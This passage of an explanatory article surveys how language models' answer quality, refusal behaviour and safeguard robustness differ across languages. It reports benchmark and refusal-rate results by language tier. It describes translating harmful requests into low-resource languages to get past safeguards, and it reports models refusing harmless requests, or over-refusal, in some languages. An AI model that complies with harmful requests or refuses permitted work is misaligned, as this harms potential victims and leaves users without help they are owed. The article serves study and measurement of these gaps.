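# Unequal helpfulness and safety of language models across languages

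## What differs between languages, and how chat models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People use them in a hundred or more languages, but the same model often gives worse answers in Yoruba or Swahili than in English, and often refuses dangerous requests less reliably in those languages. According to *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), what companies present as a single global model behaves more like a collection of systems whose abilities and failures depend on the user's language.

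### Three gaps

If someone asks a chat model in English whether a product is safe for people, it may give a correct warning with reasons. The same question in Hausa, which tens of millions of people in West Africa speak, may get a vague, irrelevant or false answer. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, presented toxic local products to Hausa users as safe for humans.

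The model may also refuse to answer her because it mistakes a question about poison for a request to help poison someone. Another user who does want to hurt someone may be refused in English but get an answer in Hausa.

These problems are distinct. An answer-quality gap exists when a model's answers to ordinary questions are less correct or less useful in one language than in another. A refusal gap exists when the model more often helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones in one language than in another. A robustness gap exists when people who deliberately try to get around a safeguard, meaning anything that should stop harmful output, succeed in one language but fail in another.

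*The Language Barrier* (2024), an early study of the subject, found that models gave both harmful answers and irrelevant answers more often in lower-resource languages. A muddled reply to a harmful request does little damage, so a model can look safe in a language only because it is bad at that language. The safety problem becomes visible if the next version is more fluent.

### High-, mid- and low-resource languages

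Most explanations of the gaps begin with the amount of digital text in each language. Developers seldom publish how much of each language a model learned from, so many studies instead use the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) calls a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, mid-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. Its high-resource group consists of English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian are mid-resource, and Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba are low-resource. A language can have official status and still fall below 0.1%, as Latvian, Irish and Maltese do in the figures that *Towards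 Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) gives for the 24 official languages of the European Union.

A large number of speakers doesn't either. The speaker numbers and shares in the table come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language proficiency from the language-services company RWS. The table applies the thresholds above.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages | Tier by the thresholds |
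|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | High |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | High |
| Korean | 80 | 0.84% | Mid |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% | Mid |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | Low |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | Low |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | Low |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | Low |

Korean and Tagalog have about the same number of speakers, but Korean has 84 times Tagalog's share of web pages. Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, has almost four times as many pages as Tagalog. A language's share depends on how much its speakers publish online and which language they choose for it, and Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine web is largely in English. Bengali is a larger example, with roughly 285 million speakers and less than 0.5% of web content, according to Roy and Roy (2026) in *Structural Silence*. They attribute the shortage mainly to the economics of producing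 content, the concentration of technology development in English-speaking places, and a lack of sustained institutional investment in Bengali material, rather than to internet access. The shortage reinforces itself because languages with more text get better models, which attract more users and more investment.

Institutional effort also affects what text collections a language has beyond the raw web. Somali has about 25 million first-language speakers and Dutch about 24 million, but *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) lists several dedicated Dutch text collections, each far larger than anything available for Somali or neighbouring languages in the Horn of Africa.

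The tiers are rough, partly because software guesses the language of each page. *CommonLID* (2026), which had native speakers label web text in 109 language varieties, reports that such software still performs poorly for many of them. Burkert and colleagues suspect that it undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, including Khmer and Tigrinya, a relative of Amharic. Such errors could easily reorder two languages near the bottom of the table, but could hardly reorder Korean and Tagalog. Researchers also define the tiers differently. Burkert and colleagues put Korean and Arabic in their top tier because the large AI companies invest in them, while *Lost in Translation* (2023), using a 2020 count of datasets, places Dutch in the same medium tier as Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian. Readers comparing studies of "low-resource languages" should check which languages each study means.

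### From web text to a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and a training program keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely. The model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving ability this way, far more of it from English than from any other language. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English.

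Text in smaller languages tends to be lower in quality as well as scarcer. *Lost in Translation* notes that web data in low- and medium-resource languages is more often pornography or nonsense, and that low-resource text comes from a narrower range of sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted pages from one such source, state media, in FineWeb-2, a filtered collection of non-English web text. This category, which includes independent public broadcasters, makes up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.0% of the Hausa pages, against 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. Splitting text into tokens adds a further handicap. In an example from Roy and Roy, the programming error "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali, so a model learns Bengali from smaller fragments that each carry less meaning.

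Burkert and colleagues had models translate into 29 languages and found that translation quality rose closely with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect line). This is strong evidence that web presence predicts ability, but languages with little web text also get less of everything else from developers, and a correlation can't separate the two effects. In the same tests, the penalty for low-resource languages shrank with successive model releases.

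A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to do so by having it imitate good answers to example requests, including polite refusals of harmful ones. People or other models write these examples, and if they write them in English, the model sees good behaviour demonstrated only in English. Public datasets suggest that the supply is skewed towards English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found that English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the dataset volume on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, while English has 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers. Chinese has 14.3% of speakers and 1.0% of the dataset volume. These figures cover datasets for every purpose, but they suggest that English has an even larger share of prepared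 data than of the open web.

Next, developers collect preference data. A person or a model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Annotators must know the language and be able to judge the answer. Such annotated data are even harder to find in low-resource languages than plain text, as Schlaepfer (2026) observes in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*. Developers commonly machine-translate English data instead, with mixed results. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined a dataset whose Hausa portion fell below its own makers' threshold for translation quality, while the Swahili portion, produced by the same process, passed comfortably. Both languages have little text, so the resource tier alone does not explain the difference. Onuoha and colleagues also found no native-language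 material on self-harm or sexual content in the African-language data they studied. Poor translation affects testing too. Where machine translation is weak, faults in a model's safety can go undiscovered, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026).

One way developers use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first use the marked pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any answer. The chat model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. English can dominate both the pairs used to train the reward model and the prompts that developers choose for the chat model to practise on. A reward model trained on few Yoruba pairs will still score Yoruba answers, but those scores may be unreliable.

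Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This removes the reward model as a source of error, but the balance of languages in the pairs directly affects the chat model. *MPO* (2025) gives an idea of the effect. It machine-translated 100 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English set of safety preferences, and measured in six languages how strongly three openly available chat models favoured the safe answer over the unsafe one. The margin was markedly smaller in the lower-resource languages.

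Developers hope that what a model learns in English will carry over to other languages. Cross-lingual transfer is a change of behaviour in one language that comes from training in another. For example, a model that learns to decline a request in English often declines it in French too. But the transfer is incomplete. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that English safety training carried over to some extent in the models of its day, but concluded that other languages needed their own safety work. Transfer can also do harm. Lemofouet and colleagues describe experiments in which fine-tuning a model on harmless data in a new language weakened its existing safety training.

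### Refusals, classifiers and judges

The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The harmless refusal rate, or over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that it declines. The first should be high and the second low. Neither means much alone, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests and be useless. Refusal selectivity is the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless one. Aziz and colleagues report both rates, and in the three models they tested, the harmful refusal rate was the one that fell sharply, from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones.

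Many developers pair the chat model with a safety classifier, or guard model, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe and can block them. The classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can also work better in some languages than in others. A service may therefore perform poorly in Hausa because of the chat model, the classifier or both.

Researchers can rarely pay people to read thousands of answers in dozens of languages, so they use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Often the judge picks the better of two answers, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. If the judge can declare ties, a model can break even with a win rate below 50%. A judge may also be weak in the very languages under study. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of their judge's verdicts on whether a reply was a refusal. The judge agreed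 with them 92.5% of the time, and it more often saw a refusal where there was none than missed a real one. Rating the quality of a Yoruba answer is harder than spotting a refusal, so a judge's accuracy on refusals is little evidence that it can rate quality well.

### Who bears each gap

The gap in answer quality means that speakers of some languages get less help. Roy and Roy give the example of a Bengali student learning to program, who must either work through an English explanation while still learning the concepts or accept weaker help in Bengali. Schlaepfer adds that companies usually charge by the token, so the same content costs more and arrives more slowly in a language that the tokenizer splits into more pieces.

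The refusal gap leaves some communities with less protection from dangerous answers, and *Lost in the Tower of Babel* argues that the risk is highest for vulnerable users with the least institutional oversight or recourse. The same communities may also lose useful answers to excessive caution. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four openly available models with copies that had their refusal mechanism removed, using harmless questions that sound sensitive. A model judge preferred the altered copy more often in most of the five other languages than in English, so safety training had reduced helpfulness more in those languages. Part of the loss came from answers that complied but gave less usable information. Many of the languages also gained less protection from the training, a combination that Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. The prompts were machine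 translated, which may explain some of the difference. Chinese, a high-resource language, also lost more helpfulness than English in most of the models, though its protection was close to the English level.

A robustness gap between languages affects everyone, because someone seeking harmful help can use free translation software to ask in a language they don't speak. The victims of a fraud or an attack may live anywhere and may never have used a chat model. English speakers therefore depend on how well a model's safeguards work in languages such as Hausa or Khmer, and a developer who tests only in English does not know how well those safeguards protect them.

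## Comparing answer quality across languages

Developers and researchers usually measure the gap in answer quality with a test. They choose some languages, prepare questions in each, give the model's answers one overall score per language, and compare each score with the English one. Each step can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is.

### Choosing languages and questions

Model performance varies so much among low-resource languages that results in one cannot stand in for the rest. In August 2024 OpenAI published scores for English and five African languages on a translated test with roughly 500 questions per language. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. Testing only Swahili would have suggested a moderate weakness and missed how poorly the model did in Yoruba and Amharic.

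Widely spoken languages can have little text online, as the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) notes. A fair test needs some of the most widely spoken languages, to show how many people a gap in quality affects, and some of the languages with the least text, to show how large the gap gets. It should report results for the two groups separately.

Most tests use a translated English exam, usually MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Scores in Yoruba and English then cover the same material, but a translator's mistake counts as the model's mistake, a problem that also affects tests of refusals. The translated questions also keep the outlook of the original exam, including its focus on topics such as American law. Their wording may be translationese that follows the English closely,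 which could make them easier for a model that learned the subject in English than questions a Yoruba speaker would type.

The alternative is to have local people write the questions. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test with 2,278 questions that 261 Indian experts wrote in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover subjects such as food, law, religion and literature. For each question, the expert listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. A model checks which items an answer satisfies, and the answer's score is the share of available points it earns.

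These questions are closer to what people in India might ask, but they differ from one language to the next. OpenAI therefore warns against comparing a model's Tamil score with its Hindi score, and uses the test to see whether newer models do better than older ones. OpenAI also kept only the questions that most of its own strongest models failed, so the test may be unfairly hard on its models compared with those of other companies. Translated exams are better for comparing languages, and local ones for finding out whether a model has the knowledge its users need, so a tester with enough money would run both.

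### Scoring and comparing with English

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because a simple program can check whether the model picked the correct option, so grading a test in Yoruba doesn't require someone who reads Yoruba. A model that understands nothing and guesses among four options will still get about 25%, so the baseline is 25% rather than zero.

The number of questions also limits how small a gap the test can detect. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the margin of error is about twice that. With 500 questions and a score of 60%, the margin is a little over 4 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, it is about 1 point. Asking the same questions in both languages makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a two-point gap on a small test is still weak evidence of a real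 difference.

Testers can report the gap as a difference in points or as a ratio. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a ratio:

relative score = 100% × (score in the language ÷ score in English)

A relative score of 95% means the model got 95 questions right in that language for every 100 it got right in English. It doesn't mean the model answered 95% of the questions correctly.

### Claude's scores relative to English

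An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, reported results on a version of MMLU that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. Claude Opus 4.1, a large model, scored 98.1% in Spanish and 80.3% in Yoruba, relative to its score in English. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of small and cheap models, scored 96.4% in Spanish and 52.7% in Yoruba on the same measure. The gap between the two models' relative scores was therefore less than two points in Spanish but more than 27 in Yoruba. A company that tried both models only in English and Spanish could easily conclude that the cheaper one was good enough, and its Yoruba-speaking customers would get worse answers as a result.

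The table contains no raw scores, so suppose that both models answered 90% of the English questions correctly. Opus would then have answered 72.3% correctly in Yoruba and Haiku 47.4%. Haiku's share of wrong answers would have risen from 10% to 52.6%. A model guessing at random would answer 25% correctly, for a relative score of 27.8%. Haiku's relative score of 52.7% is closer to that than to its English score of 100%.

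The current version of the page covers newer models and uses a different translation of the exam, Global-MMLU, which exists in 42 languages. Anthropic gives results for 14 of them besides English. All four models score lowest in Yoruba, with Swahili and Bengali just above it. The table below compares these three languages with Spanish, with the older models first.

| Model | Exam | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
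|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Human-translated MMLU | 98.1% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human-translated MMLU | 98.2% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Human-translated MMLU | 96.4% | 90.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
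| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 98.1% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Haiku's Yoruba figure in the last column rises from 52.7% to 87.0% in one generation, but Anthropic changed the exam and the models at the same time. No model appears on both exams, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the model. Professional translators produced the older version, while Global-MMLU combines the work of professionals, volunteers and Google Translate, so the Yoruba questions may be easier or harder to understand than before.

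The settings also changed. The older models used extended thinking, Anthropic's term for writing out reasoning before answering. The newer ones ran at the maximum effort level, which allows the most reasoning and costs the most. Someone using Haiku 5.5 at a lower effort level may see a larger gap.

Anthropic also left out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model didn't answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. That share is far too small to explain Haiku's apparent improvement, but larger than the 1.5 points that Fable 5.2 loses in Yoruba. The questions a model doesn't answer are unlikely to be a random sample.

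A real improvement in Yoruba still seems likely because the tables differ so much. Anthropic could measure it by running Haiku 4.5 on Global-MMLU at a comparable effort level. Comparisons within each table are more reliable, and Haiku loses the most in both. Even the new losses are not trivial. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% in English, it would get 78.3% in Yoruba, with more than twice as many wrong answers.

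### What an average conceals

Few published figures for rival models break results down this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports a score of 92.6% on MMMLU, the human-translated exam in 14 languages that Anthropic used in its older table. This is an average of raw scores, so it doesn't show the Yoruba result or the gap with English. In an earlier comparison, Google DeepMind reported 91.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 91.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's average is close to the other two even though its relative score in Yoruba is 79.7%.

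An average across languages can hide a very low score in one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5's 14 relative scores average 90.0%, even though its score in Yoruba is 52.7%, because twelve of the languages are above 90%. Such averages mostly reflect performance in better-resourced languages, which are usually the majority of those tested.

Averages can still show differences between large and small models. For Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, Google DeepMind reports MMMLU scores of 85.2% for the largest version and 60.0% for the smallest, which can run on a phone. Part of that difference would exist in English too. But people with cheap phones and poor internet connections are the most likely to depend on small models, and many of them speak low-resource languages.

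In 2025, OpenAI published separate GPT-5 scores for each language. According to *GPT-5*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored marginally higher than OpenAI's older o3 model in eight languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, slightly lower in five, four of them Western European, and the same in Brazilian Portuguese. A few months later, OpenAI called the MMMLU benchmark saturated, meaning the best models all score so highly that it can hardly distinguish them. Meanwhile, Anthropic made its reporting more specific by adding the accuracy gap between English and a number of low-resource languages to its system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany its models, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

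### A harder exam with identical questions

When models do well on an exam in nearly every language, a harder exam may still reveal differences between languages. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds one from MMLU-Pro, a more difficult English successor to MMLU with ten options per question and more problems that require reasoning. It has the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages, including Wolof, Zulu, Yoruba and Swahili.

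Four specialists first corrected errors in the English questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then translated them, criticised its own translation and revised it. An OpenAI model compared the result with the original and flagged serious discrepancies for people to fix. Finally, for 15 of the languages, two professional translators rated 280 questions each for accuracy, fluency and completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. Only the Yoruba law questions scored low enough for the team to retranslate the whole subject.

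The questions' average accuracy rating was 4.06 for Yoruba and 4.14 for Wolof, compared with 4.70 for Chinese and 4.90 for Korean. These are good ratings, but the questions are slightly less accurate in the languages where models do worst, so a small part of the measured gap may come from the questions rather than the models. Nobody rated the questions in the other 14 languages this way.

Xuan and colleagues tested 36 models in the first half of 2025, usually after showing them five worked examples. The table gives raw scores for six of the models.

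| Model | English | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 53.4% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 80.7% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 49.3% | 36.9% |
| o4-mini | 73.7% | 71.8% | 66.9% | 54.9% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 55.4% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 28.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 71.5% | 47.8% | 35.2% | 23.1% | 8.1% |

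The stronger models score nearly as well in Hindi as in English, but all models score far lower in Yoruba and Wolof. A model's English score is also a poor guide to its scores in other languages. Phi-4 beats Llama 3.3 by almost six points in English but trails it by more than eight in Yoruba. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-4.1 in Yoruba but drops to 24.1% in Wolof, which Anthropic's table does not include.

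Xuan and colleagues report a largest gap of 24.3 points, between the best score any model achieved in French or Indonesian and the best score any model achieved in Yoruba. This figure therefore applies to users who always have the best model for their language. The gap can be much larger for someone using a particular model. Phi-4, for example, scores 48 points lower in Yoruba than in English.

Model size matters here, as it did for Claude. Xuan and colleagues compared four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that differ mainly in size. The largest scored 12.6 points higher than the smallest in English (71.8% against 59.2%) and 20.5 points higher in Wolof (26.1% against 5.6%). Reasoning before answering helped in some cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, scored 9.3 points higher in Yoruba than DeepSeek-V3, which does not. But when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned, its Yoruba score fell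 from 25.7% to 18.8%, while its Zulu score nearly doubled.

Some of the results can't be measurements of knowledge. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 0.0% in Czech but between 22% and 29% in Hungarian, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian. Guessing among ten options should produce about 10%, so the model most likely gave its Czech answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English and 70.6% in Serbian, and it is hard to believe that this reflects its abilities. Qwen3-32B gained 43.2 points in Russian when given five worked examples instead of none, and so few examples cannot have taught it that much chemistry or law. When a score is far below that of a related language, or below the level of guessing, it is worth reading some of the answers before reporting a language gap.

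Nearly all of these models now have successors, so the results are dated, and the 2026 Claude models might do far better. But near-parity between languages on an easy exam doesn't guarantee near-parity on a hard one. DeepSeek-R1's Yoruba score on MMLU-ProX is 72% of its English score, a larger drop than any current Claude model has on Global-MMLU.

### What multiple-choice exams miss

A multiple-choice exam tests whether a model can recognise the right answer among the options. A mother who asks in Yoruba how to treat her child's fever needs the model to come up with the answer itself, write it in Yoruba she can follow, and mention the signs that mean she should go to a clinic. A model could get every multiple-choice medical question right and still give her a short, vague reply or use an English term she does not know. Real conversations also involve current events, follow-up questions and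 users' false assumptions.

Giving a model tasks that it either completes or fails is one way to get closer to real use without having to judge prose. LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface* reports results for programming tasks in ten languages, with five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5 completed 73.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%. LILT sells translation services and has an interest in finding language problems, but a pass rate leaves less room for interpretation than an opinion about style. These scores are averages over the ten languages, so, like MMMLU scores, they rank the models but don't show the gap between languages.

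### The same questions in English and Persian

Another approach is to ask the same open question in two languages and compare the answers. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, did this in March 2026 with questions about Iran, Israel and the war that had begun in February. Its report, *Lost in Translation*, has the same title as the 2023 study of web data in smaller languages. The ADL gave eight prompts to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, each ten times in English and ten times in Persian. It reports a total of 800 responses, although this design would produce 640.

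For all four chatbots, the ADL judged the English answers more complete, better grounded in facts and clearer in rejecting antisemitic ideas than the Persian ones. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. When the researchers asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini's English answers named the war and mentioned American casualties, while its Persian answers discussed what might happen if a war broke out.

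The ADL separates failures of this kind, which it calls capability and knowledge gaps, from interpretive gaps, where a chatbot is less willing to call something antisemitic. One prompt contained a Persian adjective meaning roughly "Jewlike" that people use as an insult. Gemini's English answers called the term antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly treated the question as one about international relations. The ADL suggests that people writing in Persian often use the word but rarely criticise it, so a model trained on such text repeats ordinary usage.

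The knowledge gaps are the stronger evidence because anyone can count links or check whether an answer mentions a war, whatever they think of the ADL's politics. The ADL does not know why the Persian answers were out of date. The chatbots may have searched the web less often when the question was in Persian, which would explain both the missing links and the missing news. If so, the problem would be in how the chatbots are set to trigger searches, and more Persian training data might not fix it.

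The interpretive findings depend more on who is judging. The ADL wrote the prompts, deliberately chose loaded terms and applied what it describes as a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, though Persian speakers reviewed the prompts and findings. Its researchers read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a sample of only 20. They give examples rather than rates, so the report doesn't show how often each chatbot failed. The headline of the ADL's press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), also overstates the evidence, because some of the Persian answers in the report do identify a conspiracy theory as such, only less firmly than the English ones. The study gives good reason to think that Persian speakers got poorer information about the war, but it is weaker evidence of how much the chatbots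 tolerated antisemitism.

### Differences in tone and values

Two answers can also differ without either being wrong. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) examined 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something with no single right answer, such as advice about a job. The sample had about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai.

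Anthropic grouped 3,307 values from its earlier research by meaning into 339 broader ones, such as honesty, encouragement and brevity, and had a Claude model mark which were present in each conversation. It then used a statistical procedure to reduce the 339 values to four scales, based on which values tend to occur together. The scales run from warmth to rigour, from deference to caution, from depth to brevity, and from candour about uncertainty to polished, confident execution. To separate Claude's behaviour from that of its users, Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

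Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and affirmed people's ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. English answers were also the most cautious and in-depth, and Arabic answers were the most deferential and brief. Claude admitted its own errors most openly when answering in Dutch. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

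Anthropic leaves open how much of this variation is desirable. Some of it may be appropriate, since languages have different conventions for politeness and an Arabic speaker may find the English style cold. A shorter answer is fine if it contains what the user needs. But if Claude corrects fewer mistakes in Hindi than in Russian, Hindi speakers are getting worse help, however friendly it is. The same is true if Claude tells Arabic speakers less about a risk than it would tell English speakers. A practical test is to translate the English answer and show it to the user. The difference is a gap in quality if the translation includes something she would have wanted to know and her own answer left out, but probably not if she only finds the translation stiff or long-winded.

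The study can't sort the differences in this way because it measured how often values appeared, not whether the advice was good. The Decoder notes that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. It also notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels, and that Anthropic could not completely rule out that the labeller behaved differently in different languages. If Sonnet 4.6 labels an ordinary polite phrase in Hindi as warmth, some of the measured difference between Hindi and English would come from the labelling rather than the responses.

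### When the judge knows the language poorly

The same difficulty affects every study that uses a model judge, including those that report win rates. A judge that is weak in Yoruba may miss a false statement or bad grammar, and may instead grade on features it can recognise, such as length, tidy formatting or familiar English words. It may also mark down a correct answer for using an unfamiliar idiom. A judge trained on much the same text as the model it grades may have the same misconceptions and so mark that model's mistakes as correct.

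These errors do not cancel out, and they can push the result either way. Let *p* be the share of answers that are truly good, *s* the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of bad answers that it accepts by mistake. The share of answers that the judge accepts is then

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Yoruba, a true gap of 30 points. In English, the judge accepts 95% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, so the model scores 86%. If the judge is lenient in Yoruba and accepts 90% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, the model scores 70% there, and the measured gap shrinks to 16 points. If the judge is strict in Yoruba instead and accepts 70% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, the same model scores 46%, and the measured gap grows to 40 points.

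Translating the answers into English before judging them, as the ADL did, shifts the problem to the translation. Translation software tends to turn clumsy text into smooth English, which hides the original's flaws from the judge, and it can add errors of its own. OpenAI's approach with IndQA is better because the grader follows criteria written by experts and relies less on its own knowledge of Indian culture, though it still has to understand the answer.

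The most reliable check is to have native speakers grade a sample of the same answers and to compare their grades with the judge's in each language separately. A single agreement rate for all languages, like an average exam score, can hide a poor result in one of them. If a judge agrees with people 95% of the time in ten languages and 60% of the time in Yoruba, its overall rate will be almost 92%.

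### What the same answer costs

Exam scores also leave out price. The software that splits text into tokens builds its list of tokens from letter sequences that are common in a sample of text, and that sample usually contains much more English than anything else. Common English words get one token each, while a word in Bengali or Amharic may be split into several, sometimes down to parts of a single character. In Roy and Roy's example of an error message, Bengali takes 2.6 times as many tokens as English, so a company that charges by the token would charge 2.6 times as much. A long Bengali document also fills the model's limited working space sooner. Differences in token counts can also distort comparisons of quality. If a tester limits every answer to 500 tokens and the same ratio holds, the Bengali answer can hold only as much content as about 190 tokens of English, and the judge may mark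 it down for being incomplete. Testers should therefore set limits high enough for every language to finish its answer, and report the number of tokens used next to the score, since users of one language may pay more than twice as much for answers of the same quality.

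## Measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests

A test of refusals needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. With only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. A model that understands nothing would also look perfectly safe if the tester counted harmful answers instead of refusals.

Studies of 2023 models, including *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* and *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT complied with harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages than in English and other high-resource languages.

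### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, all small and from 2024. The harmful requests came from public English test sets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as a refusal or not.

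The table shows averages over the three models. The harmless rates for high- and mid-resource languages are averages of the published per-language results.

| Language tier | Harmful refusal rate | Harmless refusal rate | Refusal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 87.9% | 1.0% | 86.9 points |
| Mid-resource | 78.9% | 1.7% | 77.2 points |
| Low-resource | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.1 points |

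In low-resource languages, the models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones, so their selectivity was 34.1 percentage points. This is 52.8 points lower than in high-resource languages. The models refused fewer harmful requests, which accounts for 44.0 points of the difference, and more harmless ones, which accounts for the other 8.8.

A model that refused at random would have a selectivity of about zero, however often it refused. Qwen's selectivity is close to zero in two languages. In Yoruba it refused 43.5% of harmful requests, its highest rate in any low-resource language, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. Testing only harmful requests would make Yoruba look like Qwen's safest low-resource language and Amharic its least safe, even though it refused harmful and harmless requests at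 similar rates in both.

The models also differ greatly. In low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%. They refused 10.1%, 5.9% and 13.5% of harmless requests, so selectivity was about 60 points for Gemma, 27 for Llama and 15 for Qwen. Gemma was more selective in Swahili than Qwen was in Chinese, and Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language. A language's tier therefore doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will behave. Yoruba has a large effect on the average refusal rate for harmless requests, which falls to 6.5% without it.

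In the human check of 600 of the judge's verdicts, all in low-resource languages, people counted 127 refusals (21.2%) and the judge counted 146 (24.3%). The low-resource refusal rates in the table are therefore probably a little too high. Agreement between the checkers and the judge ranged from 97% in Swahili to 88% in Burmese. The checkers had machine translations of the replies to help them, and a translation can make a garbled reply look clearer than it was.

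### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

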